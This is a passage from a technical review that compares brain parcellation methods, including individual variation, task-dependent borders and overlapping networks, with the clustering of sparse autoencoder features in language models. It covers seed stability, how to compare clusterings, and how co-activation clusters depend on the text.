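where $l_{ab}$ is the number of edges between them, $K_a$ and $K_b$ are their numbers of edge-ends, and $m$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. Because $m$ is in the formula, whether two groups merge depends on parts of the graph that have nothing to do with either.

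In the earlier example, the three chess features and three cooking features form two triangles with one edge between them. Each triangle has 7 edge-ends, and the graph has 7 edges. With $\gamma = 1$, the right-hand side is 3.5, so the triangles stay separate. Adding features on other topics, with no links to chess or cooking, lowers the right-hand side as the total number of edges grows. At 24 edges it is 1.02 and the triangles are still separate, but at 25 it is 0.98 and merging them raises modularity.

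In large graphs, the limit affects much larger groups. Bhalla and colleagues' graph has about 21 million edges. With $\gamma = 1$, merging two groups of 80 features would raise modularity even if each group were fully connected internally and only one edge joined them. Their 814 clusters have at most about 80 features on average, so the score and resolution they used matter.

Raising $\gamma$ separates small groups but can break up large ones. Suppose a graph of 100 edges contains the two triangles and a separate group of ten features that are all linked to one another. The triangles stay apart only if $\gamma$ is above 4.08, but the group of ten splits when $\gamma$ is above 2.47, so no single value recovers both the triangles and the larger group.

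The Constant Potts Model avoids this. It merges two groups if $l_{ab} > \gamma\, n_a n_b$, where $n_a$ and $n_b are the numbers of features in each group, so the rest of the graph doesn't affect the decision. Any $\gamma$ between 0.11 and 1 keeps the triangles apart and the group of ten together. The user still has to choose $\gamma$, but a given value means the same thing in every graph, which makes it easier to compare graphs from SAEs of different widths. With modularity, the new features in a wider SAE could cause two old clusters to merge just by adding edges elsewhere.

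### Testing a range of numbers

Since no criterion settles the number of clusters or the SAE width, a clustering study should repeat its main analysis over a range of both. It could use 2 to 100 clusters, or a comparable range of $\gamma$, on SAEs of at least three widths. SAEs of several widths already exist for Gemma-2-2b, the model in which Li and colleagues found their lobes, so researchers don't always have to train their own. The study should report each cluster's share of energy as well as its number of features.

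A claim that features for code group together should hold at most settings, and the study should report where it fails. A claim that there are exactly 12 clusters is much harder to support. Twelve would have to do clearly better than 11 and 13 on a criterion chosen in advance, at more than one width, and the same criterion should not single out 12 in equally smooth data without groups. If a result appears at only one setting, the clusters may still be useful there, for instance for predicting the effects of training, but the study can't present their number as a property of the model.

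It also helps to check whether small clusters fit inside larger ones. Hierarchical methods guarantee that they do, so the check is informative only for methods such as k-means and spectral clustering, which regroup the features from scratch for each number of clusters. When Li and colleagues went from two lobes to three, mainly the English lobe divided. If the features lay along an even gradient, the middle third would have taken features from both halves. The result is therefore some evidence against an even gradient, though an uneven one could produce it too. Going from two lobes to four would be less informative, because the quarters of an even gradient also fit inside its halves.

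## Does a map drawn for one brain or model fit another?

Most of the atlases described so far map an average brain. Their makers aligned scans from many people, averaged the connectivity and divided the result into regions. Such a map can be highly reproducible without fitting any one person very well, because the same border lies in a slightly different place in each person.

Suppose that a correlation drops abruptly from 0.8 to 0.2 at a certain border, and that the border's position varies evenly over 20 millimetres from person to person. Averaged across people, the correlation falls by only 0.03 per millimetre, so a sharp edge in every individual becomes a gentle slope. Small regions can disappear. If everyone has a region 10 millimetres wide but its centre varies evenly over 30 millimetres, no point lies inside the region in more than a third of people, so a map that gives each point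 its most common label will leave the region out.

The newborn map by Myers and colleagues fitted new data best when about half of the cortex belonged to no parcel. Averaging across babies may explain this. Either newborns have no firm borders yet, or their borders differ in position. To find out, Labonte, Moser and colleagues (2025) mapped eight newborns individually in *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth*, with about 78 minutes of usable data each. They cut off only the highest tenth of the boundary values, yet parcels made from half of a baby's data still fitted the other half better than rotated copies of those parcels did, by 4.4 standard deviations on average. Connectivity correlated at 0.78 between two halves of one baby's data and at 0.62 between babies. Newborns therefore seem to have borders already, but in different places in each baby.

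### Ten people scanned at midnight

Precision mapping means scanning a few people for hours each instead of many people for minutes each. For *Precision functional mapping of individual human brains* (2017), Gordon, Laumann and colleagues scanned each of ten adults for five hours at rest and six hours during tasks. They called the dataset the Midnight Scan Club because every session started at midnight.

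One study tested how much data a personal map needs by comparing maps made from different amounts of scanning with a separate 70 minutes from the same person. It excluded one participant who kept falling asleep. For the rest, the correlations between parcels took 30 minutes of data to reach an average agreement of 0.85, and the assignment of parcels to networks took 90 minutes to reach a Dice coefficient of 0.75. Yeo and colleagues had about ten minutes per person, which is enough for a map averaged across 1,000 people but not for a map of any one of them.

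The personal maps broadly resembled the average but contained pieces that it lacked. Seven of the ten people had a patch of the salience network low in the middle of the frontal lobe, where group maps show only the default network. In one of these people, Gordon and colleagues found that two neighbouring points there had very different connectivity, although the same points looked almost identical in the average of all ten. Five people had an extra piece of another network in the side of the frontal lobe, and six had a piece of a visual network in the parietal lobe. These differences are unlikely to be noise, because unusual features of a person's map corresponded to that person's responses in tasks.

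The average can also misrepresent how networks connect to one another. In a graph of the averaged data, two networks involved in attention and control sat at the centre, with the others around them. None of the ten individuals had this arrangement. The networks for higher functions formed a ring in eight of them and a line in the other two. These descriptions come from drawings of the graphs, and the numerical support is mixed. Global efficiency, which measures how short the paths through a graph are, differed significantly between people, but modularity did not.

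### Three ways in which brains differ

Gordon and Nelson (2021), in *Three types of individual variation in brain networks*, distinguish variation in the strength of connections, the location of regions, and topology (which regions a network has).

For example, one strip of cortex at the front of the brain looks much the same in everyone, but it connects more strongly to the default network in some people and to the salience network in others. A map of networks therefore assigns the strip to different networks in different people, even though its location is the same.

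In Nelson's own brain, one region of a small memory network lies on the outer side of the hemisphere, about 30 millimetres from its usual place on the inner face. Aligning the scans distorts positions by only about one millimetre, too little to explain the shift. A neighbouring region is nearly twice its usual area and fills the gap.

An area called 55b is a single patch in most people but is split into separate pieces in some. In the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack's brain, a spot in the frontal lobe belongs to a different network from the tissue around it. Gordon and Nelson can't tell whether this spot is an extra area, a displaced one, or an ordinary one with unusual connections.

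A fixed atlas can make the three hard to tell apart. If a region sits elsewhere in one person's brain, its parcel averages signals from the wrong tissue, and the person seems to have weak connections there. The error is largest for small regions, because a given shift puts more of the region outside its parcel. This confusion may be one reason large studies find only weak links between people's connectivity and their behaviour.

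### Testing an atlas against regions found in each person

Researchers can check an atlas with a functional localizer, a scan that finds a region in one person by what it responds to. Wen, Ezzo and colleagues (2025), in *Functional localization of visual motion area FST in humans*, showed moving dots to nine people. They outlined two regions by hand in each hemisphere: hMT/MST, which responds to ordinary movement across the visual field, and a probable human version of the monkey area FST, which responds to movement towards and away from the viewer. They then used the Dice coefficient to measure how much each region overlapped with the areas of the same name in the Glasser atlas.

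| Region | Median overlap in individuals | Overlap after averaging over people | Highest possible at these sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| hMT/MST | 43% | 64% | 87% |
| FST | 11% | 28% | 67% |

The last column is calculated from the regions' average areas. The hand-drawn FST is about half the size of the atlas's version, so it would score only 67% even if it lay entirely inside that version. Wen and colleagues drew their outlines conservatively, which makes the overlap look worse than it might be. They also aligned the atlas to each person using only cortical folds. Overlap rose for both regions after averaging, as expected if the atlas describes the average person. But FST's overlap was still only 28%, so differences between people can't be the only problem. The atlas and the localizer may define different areas.

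*What is the relationship between functionally localized brain regions* (Rahabi, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract that Glasser coauthored, compared the atlas with four regions that respond most to faces, places, bodies and written words, respectively. When localizer scans identified these regions in each person, all four showed a strong preference for their category in held-out data. In the closest Glasser areas, the preference was much weaker for places and bodies, and it was reversed for faces and words. Restricting the analysis to the tenth of each area with the clearest signal did not help.

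Testing on held-out data rules out circular selection, but the comparison still favours the localizers because they select tissue by the same preference the test measures. The Glasser areas are based on several kinds of measurement and may each contain both face-selective and other tissue. But for a study of face perception, this possible mixing is enough reason not to rely on the atlas alone.

### Why researchers still use group atlases

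Two laboratories that use the same group atlas can compare results parcel by parcel, but parcel 57 in one person's own map has no automatic counterpart in another's. Even precision mapping depends on group maps to match networks between people. Gordon and colleagues named each network in their ten individuals by its similarity to a set of templates. Group maps also capture much that people share. The resting-state atlases that Zhi and colleagues tested predicted where task responses change in people who had not contributed data to the atlases.

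The other advantage is shorter scanning time. Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues note in *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* (2024) that a precise personal map may take 40 to 60 minutes of resting scans, which is hard on children and patients. An American study of almost 12,000 children collects 20 minutes from each.

Statistical models can reduce the scan time needed to map one person's brain by also using data from a group. In *Individual-Specific Areal-Level Parcellations Improve Functional Connectivity Prediction of Behavior*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2021) adjust Schaefer and colleagues' 400-parcel atlas to fit each person. Their maps from ten minutes of data generalised better to new scans of the same people, at rest and during tasks, than maps that other methods produced from 150 minutes.

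The principle is easiest to see for a single number, such as the strength of one connection. Let $\mu$ be the group average, $\tau^2$ the variance between people, $\bar x$ one person's average over $n$ scans and $s^2$ the variance between scans of the same person. If both kinds of variation are normal, the best estimate for that person is

$$\hat\theta = w\,\bar x + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}$$

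If the variance between people is $\tau^2 = 1$ and the variance between scans of the same person is $s^2 = 4$, a single scan gets a weight of 0.2 and the group average gets 0.8. With 12 scans, the person's own data get 0.75. The estimate relies most on the group average in regions where people differ little and scans of the same person differ a lot, such as the cortex for touch and movement. Kong and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole connectivity profiles and add rules about where parcels can lie.

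Such a method probably needs more data to detect something unusual, like Nelson's displaced region. Gordon and Nelson doubt that any current method handles differences in topology well. The ten-minute result supports both personal maps and group atlases, because the method needs a good group map to start from.

A probabilistic atlas, another compromise, records the share of people in whom each brain location belongs to a given network. Hermosillo and colleagues made such maps from two separate groups of about 3,000 children, and the maps for one network correlated at 0.9996. Agreement was far lower for single children. Maps from two halves of one child's data had an average normalised mutual information of 0.42, where identical maps score 1. The average map is therefore stable across large groups, but it may not fit a given child.

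### What counts as an individual for a model?

With language models, "another individual" could mean three things.

| What is new | What stays the same | Rough counterpart in brain imaging |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE | The model and all its activations | The same brain, measured in another way |
| The model's random starting values | Its design and training text | A second person |
| The model itself | Perhaps some of the training text | A person with a very different anatomy and history |

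Any disagreement between two SAEs trained on the same model comes from the SAEs, so training another one is more like changing the measuring method than scanning another person. Researchers have not yet shown that a group of features belongs to the model if it appears with only one of the SAEs. But when a group appears in only one of two models, both maps may be right, just as a map of Nelson's brain and the group atlas can both be right.

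*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a few unusually large values can dominate the variation in a model's activations, and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different random starting values (seeds) reconstruct this same component with different features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared features that fire on a single word or word piece across six models and three families of SAEs. The effect of deleting such a feature differed more between SAE families than between model sizes within a family.

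A new SAE changes more than a new analysis of old scans would, because it replaces the features being clustered. It is like using a second scanner that divides the same brain into voxels of different shapes.

### How many features recur?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. Because features have no fixed order, the researchers matched them across each pair with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs for a small model, Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B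 shared 30%.

Training SAEs with more seeds reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these features are easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so an SAE can miss features that a person would readily understand.

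*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on an even smaller Pythia model and varied how many features may fire on each token. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a much smaller SAE, with only 15 features, to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types, and retrained it with five seeds.

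| Model | Features in the SAE | Share that recurs | Condition for recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% | Same partner and cosine of 0.7 for encoder and decoder, in one other SAE |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | The same |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% | Decoder cosine of 0.7 in at least 95% of the other SAEs |
| Pythia-70M, 64 active per token | 8,192 | 64% | Decoder cosine of 0.7 in both other SAEs |
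| Pythia-70M, 256 active per token | 8,192 | 3% | The same |
| ORZ-7B, a reasoning model | 15 | 93% | One-to-one partner with a cosine above 0.7, averaged over pairs of SAEs |

The rows are not directly comparable. The GPT-2 criterion is stricter in one respect, because a feature must recur in nearly every run. Between two runs, the average GPT-2 feature had a 75% chance of reappearing. Still, wider SAEs clearly tend to be less consistent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found the same trend in a single family of SAEs, where 92% of features had matches in the SAE with 512 features, 87% in the one with 4,096 and 55% in the one with 32,768.

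The amount of training data affects whether SAE features recur, much as scanning time affects brain parcellations. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where Li and colleagues found their lobes. For one type of SAE, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't indicate that features will recur. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random values. SAEs trained from different seeds might therefore give lower figures.

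Google's Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its makers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed, so comparing them can show whether a result depends on width, but not whether it depends on the seed.

More training data does not remove the problem entirely. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of features that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Deleting these features harms the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than deleting others. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, although many features still had convincing descriptions. Measuring stability across seeds therefore reveals a failure that is not visible in interpretability scores.

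### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency between training runs as a matter of course. If features change with the seed, other groups can't replicate a finding about one of them, and somebody has to interpret every new SAE from scratch. They propose a score that averages the cosines of the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $n$ features each:

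$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\!\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|$$

They reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of features to fire on each token, and concluded that high consistency is attainable. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42% than it seems to, because 0.80 is an average similarity and the percentages are shares of features that pass a threshold. If half of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half of the features would pass a threshold of 0.7.

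The two groups disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues prove that two TopK SAEs must find the same features if both reconstruct suitable data perfectly and no two sparse combinations of features give the same vector. In artificial data with 16 true features, their TopK SAE recovered the features better than a standard one, scoring 0.97 against 0.63 on a similar measure. In real language models, Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, and their standard SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. The SAE in the artificial test was given the true number of features, which nobody knows for a real model.

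### Do features recur in other models?

None of these seed studies retrained the language model, so their percentages don't show how much two models would differ if only their random starting values differed. There is some evidence of similarity between different kinds of models. Lan and colleagues (2024), cited by both Ghosh and colleagues and Lim and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar across language models, especially in the middle layers. But Gröger and colleagues (2026), also cited by Lim and colleagues, found that most of the apparent agreement between networks on overall structure disappeared after a correction for chance, while agreement on which inputs are close neighbours remained. That result concerns inputs, not features, but it is a reason to doubt that large lobes will carry over just because small neighbourhoods do.

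*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) grouped features by co-activation in two models of gene activity in cells. The Leiden algorithm found 6 to 12 groups per layer in one model and 5 to 7 in the other. These similar counts are weak evidence that the two models' groups correspond, just as similar counts were weak evidence that the three brain maps with about 180 areas matched.

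### Clusters have hardly been tested

No published study appears to have tested whether retraining an SAE reproduces a full clustering of its features. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that broad semantic clusters "may remain more consistent" than single features, but offers no test to support this. Bhalla and colleagues computed their 814 clusters once, from one SAE, and used them in all later steps. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues also worked with a single SAE and leave open whether their groupings would persist in newer types of SAE.

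Some findings suggest that clusters should be more stable than their members. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together span nearly the same subspace in every run. Two SAEs may describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. In artificial data with 20 true features in one plane, individual features reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the SAEs partly recovered the plane. Lim and colleagues found that features recur more often when they have many close neighbours. Clusters based on decoder direction consist largely of such features.

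The 15-feature SAE also supports this, since each of its features acts as a broad category. But a small SAE learns its categories directly, while clustering 16,000 features depends on further choices, including the similarity score, and often on a random start. Two SAEs with nearly the same features could still give different clusters if several ways of dividing them are almost equally good.

### Comparing two clusterings

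The adjusted Rand index (ARI), introduced above for brain maps, compares two divisions of the same items. Two SAEs have different features, so a researcher must find something they have in common before using the ARI to compare their clusters.

One way is to match the features, keep the good matches and compare their cluster labels. Suppose six pairs of features pass the threshold:

| Matched pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
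|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster in the first SAE | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Cluster in the second SAE | X | X | Y | Y | Y | Y |

Six items form 15 combinations of two. The first SAE puts 6 of these combinations in the same cluster and the second puts 7. They agree on 10 of the 15: both put 4 together and both keep 6 apart. The Rand index is therefore $R = 10/15 = 0.67$. With the same cluster sizes, chance alone would give $(6\times7 + 9\times8)/15 = 7.6$ agreements, or $E = 0.51$. So

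$$\text{ARI} = \frac{0.667 - 0.507}{1 - 0.507} = 0.32$$

The clusters' names don't affect the index. Only one feature has moved to a different cluster, but with so few items, that puts the index well below 1.

An ARI computed this way describes only the matched features. If two SAEs share 42% of their features, even a perfect score leaves more than half of each dictionary untested, and the matched features are the more stable ones. The study should therefore report the share of matched features next to the index. A strict threshold also creates the same confusion as a fixed brain atlas, because a feature whose direction has shifted to a cosine of 0.65 counts as missing. Even a high cosine doesn't guarantee that two features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image model, recommends also reporting how many pairs have the same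 effect on the output.

Matching features by direction works only within one model, because separately trained models don't share coordinates. Between models, features can be matched by how similarly they fire on the same text. Lim and colleagues checked this within one model. The firing strengths of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

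The other way avoids matching by running the same text through both SAEs, labeling each token with the cluster whose features account for most of the activity there, and computing the ARI over tokens. This uses every feature and works for different models, provided that both sets of labels refer to the same stretches of text. However, the text itself creates agreement. If both clusterings merely separate code from prose, they will label tokens almost identically in any pair of models. Computing the ARI within each document type removes much of this effect.

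As with brain maps, a high adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how closely two clusterings agree, is not evidence of real borders. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026), a study of how students learn online, found clusters that recurred almost perfectly in resampled data, though some had a silhouette score of only about 0.2, meaning they were poorly separated from other clusters.

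Hermosillo and colleagues judged their personal maps by comparing agreement within a person with agreement between people. The same design would suit feature clusters, though nobody seems to have tried it. Researchers could train two SAEs on each of several models, then compare the ARI within models with the ARI between them. Both should be measured the same way, such as from labels on shared tokens. If the ARI is 0.9 within models and 0.5 between them, the models probably differ in how their features group. If both are 0.5, differences between SAEs could account for all of the disagreement, and there would be no evidence that the models differ.

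## Can one fixed map without overlaps serve every task?

A map that fits a person's brain at rest can fit less well once that person starts a task. Most atlases assume that borders stay fixed whatever the brain is doing and that every location belongs to exactly one parcel. Neuroscientists dispute both assumptions. Clusterings of a model's features usually also assume that clusters stay the same whatever mix of text the model processes and that each feature belongs to exactly one cluster.

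### Do borders move with the task?

Constable argues that no single functional atlas exists. Anatomy hardly changes during a scan, but a typical parcel contains millions of neurons, and different subsets of them fire together under different conditions. If a functional region is a set of neurons that work together, its borders depend on what the person is doing. Even a voxel is a parcel, with borders set by the scanner, and he doubts that smaller parcels would solve the problem unless each contained a single neuron.

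The main evidence comes from *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual* (2020). Constable himself was the participant in its main dataset, which has 30 sessions, each with six tasks and two rest periods. For every scan, the researchers started from the same 268-parcel map and picked a representative voxel in each parcel. They then reassigned the other voxels to the representative with the most similar signal, while keeping each parcel in one piece. Maps from the same condition were more alike than maps from different conditions. A classifier given only the parcel sizes identified the condition with an average accuracy of 71%, compared with about 13% for guessing. Two other datasets gave similar results.

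Critics compare this to the butterfly effect, because a small local change could make the algorithm redraw the whole map. In the earlier example of three equal groups at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, suppose a task moves the middle group from 0.99 to 1.01. K-means with two clusters then joins it to the right group instead of the left, so a shift of 0.02 moves a third of the voxels to a different cluster. The classifier's accuracy does not answer this objection, because a small change that recurs whenever somebody does the task would redraw the map the same way each time.

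Constable replies that connectivity also changes inside parcels whose borders are fixed. Luo and Constable (2022), in *Inside information*, used scans of 493 people during seven tasks and two periods of rest. For each scan, they computed the homogeneity of each of the 268 parcels in a fixed atlas. A classifier trained on these numbers from nine tenths of the people identified the tasks of the others far better than chance. It could not tell the two rest scans apart, which suggests that it was detecting what people were doing. Atlases with 368 and 1,041 parcels worked about as well, and so did a map restricted to voxels that stayed in the same parcel in all nine conditions.

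This answers the objection about redrawn borders, but homogeneity can change even if no voxels regroup. If all the voxels in a parcel share a signal with variance $\sigma^2$ and each adds its own noise with variance $\nu^2$, any two of them correlate at

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

With $\nu^2 = 3$, a task that doubles $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 2 raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.40, even though every voxel is doing the same thing as before. Bijsterbosch, Harrison and colleagues (2020) warn in *Challenges and future directions for representations of functional brain organization* that changes in signal strength can look like changes in connectivity. Nine of the 20 parcels that helped Luo and Constable's classifier most were in the occipital lobe, which processes vision, and pictures on a screen could produce a stronger shared signal there. Luo and Constable's result is good evidence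 that connectivity inside parcels depends on the task, but weaker evidence that neurons form new groups.

### One person's maps across tasks

Hakonen, Dahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Individual connectivity-based parcellations reflect functional properties of human auditory cortex*, compared how much brain maps change with the task and with the person. They scanned 30 people on different days, twice at rest and once or twice during tasks with sounds and speech. They made group maps of the auditory cortex with 4, 6 and 11 networks, then adjusted each map to each person's data, separately for rest and tasks. The table gives the overlap between maps as Dice coefficients, with ranges covering the three network counts and both hemispheres.

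| Maps compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same person, two rest sessions | 69–78% |
| Same person, rest and tasks | 62–74% |
| Different people, both at rest | 57–68% |
| Different people, both during tasks | 55–66% |

In all six cases, a person's task map resembled their own rest map more than other people's task maps. But in five of the six, two rest maps of the same person were even more alike, so the task did make a difference. In two cases, one person's rest and task maps were not significantly more alike than two people's rest maps. All the individual maps started from the same group map, which probably raised every percentage, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. The method also keeps the number of networks fixed, so it could not have found a network that exists only during a task.

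Across the whole cortex, connectivity depends more on the person than on the task. In *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018) measured connectivity between 333 regions in nine members of the Midnight Scan Club, at rest and during four tasks. They compared these sets of connections using Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation. Sets from different people, tasks and sessions had an average similarity of 0.56. Similarity was 0.52 higher when the sets came from the same person, and another 0.26 higher when they also came from the same task. When the sets came from different people, sharing a task added only 0.04. In ordinary correlations, similarity is about 0.51 for different people and tasks, 0.79 for the same person, and 0.87 for the same person and task.

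### Small changes that a classifier can detect

These findings are compatible with those of Constable's group because a classifier's accuracy depends on how consistent a change is as well as on its size. Suppose a task shifts each of 268 independent parcel measurements by only a fifth of a standard deviation. A classifier would correctly distinguish the task from rest 54% of the time using one measurement, and 95% of the time using all 268. Real parcels are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a classifier can still identify the task from a map that stays largely the same.

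Luo and Constable's own figures support this. On average, about 80% of a parcel's voxels stayed in that parcel in all nine conditions. The method favours stability, because it keeps the number of parcels fixed and each parcel's representative is usually near its centre. Even so, the regrouping they found was mostly at the edges of parcels.

Borders can also seem to move when the underlying patches are fixed. For example, an algorithm might have to divide four patches in a row, A, B, C and D, into three parcels. If C and D respond alike during one task, the algorithm returns A, B and CD, missing the border between C and D. If A and B respond alike during another task, it returns AB, C and D, missing the border between A and B.

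*A hierarchical Bayesian brain parcellation framework for fusion of functional imaging datasets* similarly models each person as having one underlying map and treats each dataset as separate evidence about it. For the cerebellum, maps that combined several task datasets outperformed maps from single datasets. We would expect this if different tasks reveal different parts of a fixed map. But if the borders move between tasks, a good average of their positions might also outperform a map made from one task.

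Constable points out that even in a map with about 5,000 parcels, the parcels still changed with the task. This seems to be evidence against fixed patches, but the researchers who made the map started by randomly dividing a coarser one, so its parcels may not have matched any real patches.

Researchers can also choose methods that bring out either the stability or the changes. *Within-individual precision mapping of brain networks exclusively using task data* (2025) found that networks from task scans closely resembled those from rest, with modest differences between tasks. Its methods deliberately extract the most stable part of the correlations. Constable himself accepts fixed atlases as a way to reduce data. He writes that the choice of atlas, between about 200 and 400 parcels, generally makes little difference to models that predict behaviour from connectivity, because many of these models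 add the selected connections into a single score. A fixed map is riskier in studies of how regions interact during a task, because a change inside a parcel can look like a change in its connections to other parcels.

### Locations with more than one role

The second assumption can fail even if nothing moves. In visual cortex, as Bijsterbosch and colleagues point out, the same tissue represents both an object's position in the visual field and the tilt of its edges. Smaller parcels may not separate two roles that share the same tissue, and they can cause new problems. Partial correlation, for example, measures the link between two parcels after removing whatever the other parcels explain. If one region is split into two parcels with nearly the same signal, controlling for one half removes the other half's links, and real connections seem to disappear.

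Averaging over a parcel could also hide opposite effects. *Supervised brain node and network construction under voxel-level functional imaging* (2025) examined the 66,066 pairs of voxels in a 364-voxel parcel. Stronger connectivity was associated with higher cognitive scores for 56% of the pairs and with lower scores for 44%. Noise would also give a nearly even split, so the example illustrates the risk but doesn't prove that the parcel has two roles.

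The alternatives to a hard partition each lose something else.

| Representation | What it can show | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard partition | Which parcel fits each location best | Second roles and gradual changes |
| Overlapping components | Several networks at one location, each with a weight | A definite list of members, unless somebody picks a cut-off |
| Gradient | Gradual change along an axis | Borders, and any change that does not follow the axis |
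| Probabilistic map | How likely each label is at a location | The reason the label is uncertain |

ICA, which some researchers have also applied to language models, produces overlapping components. Constable notes that brain studies often use fewer than 100 of them, so they can be coarser than a parcellation with 400 parcels. A gradient instead places every location on a continuous scale according to its connectivity. The main gradient of the cortex runs from areas for sensation and movement to areas that combine several kinds of information.

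Probabilistic maps often show differences between people or uncertainty rather than overlapping components. A location with a 50% probability for each of two networks may belong to one network in half of the people and to the other in the rest, without serving both in anyone. In a map of one person, the same figure may only mean that there is too little data to decide. Hermosillo and colleagues let users of their online atlas choose the probability threshold that turns the map into regions. A high threshold keeps the locations that belong to the same network in most people and leaves the others unlabeled.

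Bijsterbosch and colleagues distinguish the best model of the brain from the best model of fMRI data. They think a hard partition into continuous areas may describe the cortex best at a large scale, because there is ample evidence for distinct areas. But fMRI blurs signals in space and time, so overlapping components may describe the data better. They cite comparisons in which overlapping components predicted people's traits better than hard partitions did. Better prediction therefore doesn't establish that the areas themselves overlap.

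The choice of representation can also change the explanation of a result. Suppose two networks have independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ of equal variance. One parcel contains only the first network, while a second parcel contains a share $w$ of the first and $1-w$ of the other. The average signals of the two parcels correlate at

$$r = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

If $w$ is 0.2 in one person and 0.4 in another, the correlation is 0.24 in the first and 0.55 in the second. A study with hard parcels would report stronger communication between the two regions in the second person, although the networks are independent in both people and only their overlap differs. Bijsterbosch and colleagues warn that in research on mental illness, such conflicting explanations could suggest conflicting treatments.

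### Feature clusters depend on the text

An SAE's decoder directions stay the same after training, whatever text the model processes, so clusters based on them are as fixed as anatomy is during a scan. Clusters based on co-activation can change with the text and with the window used to count co-activations.

In an earlier example, two features that fire independently in half of all code blocks, and nowhere else, had a phi of 0.44 when a fifth of the blocks were code. For any share $c$ of code, their phi is

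$$\phi = \frac{1-c}{2-c}$$

Phi is close to 0.50 when code is rare, 0.33 when half of the corpus is code, and 0 when all of it is. A clustering algorithm could therefore group the two features in a mixed corpus and separate them in a corpus of code, even though the model is the same.

The size of the window used to count co-occurrence can matter even more. Suppose half of the text is code, and two features each fire on 1% of code tokens, never on the same token and never in prose. Their phi is −0.005 when counted by token, but about 0.86 when counted in blocks of 256 tokens, because both features fire in most code blocks and neither fires in any prose block. Within the code blocks alone, phi is again about zero. The lobes that Li and colleagues found therefore describe how features group in one text collection at one scale.

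A feature for numbers illustrates the problem with giving each feature one label. Suppose a corpus is 40% code, 40% fiction, 10% histories full of dates and 10% recipes. The number feature fires in half the blocks of each kind of text except fiction, where it never fires. Its phi is 0.36 with a feature that fires in every code block and nowhere else, and 0.15 with a similar feature for recipes. If code and recipes swap shares, the two values swap too. A hard clustering would probably put the number feature with code in the first corpus and with recipes in the second.

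For each document type, the share of blocks in which the feature fires would be the same in both corpora, so these shares describe the feature better than either label. Computing them requires knowing the document types, however, and they don't show whether the feature affects the model's output in the same way in each type.

Belonging to several groups also means something different for a feature than for a patch of cortex. The number feature may belong to several groups because it does one job, recognising numbers, in several kinds of text. A wider SAE might split it into separate features for numbers in code, dates and recipes, each of which would fit into one group. The amount of overlap between clusters can therefore depend on the SAE's width.

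Some methods described earlier already allow overlap, including the ICA networks of Liu and colleagues and the marker features of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando. Spectral clustering also produces something like a gradient before its final k-means step, because the eigenvectors give every feature a position on a continuous scale. A plot of those positions can show that a feature lies halfway between two groups, but not whether it belongs to both or neither.

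### A test on code, dialogue and scientific text

Researchers could measure how much feature clusters depend on the text by comparing different kinds of text with random halves of the same kind, much as Hakonen and colleagues compared tasks with repeated rest scans. No published study appears to have done this for SAE features, so the following is a proposal:

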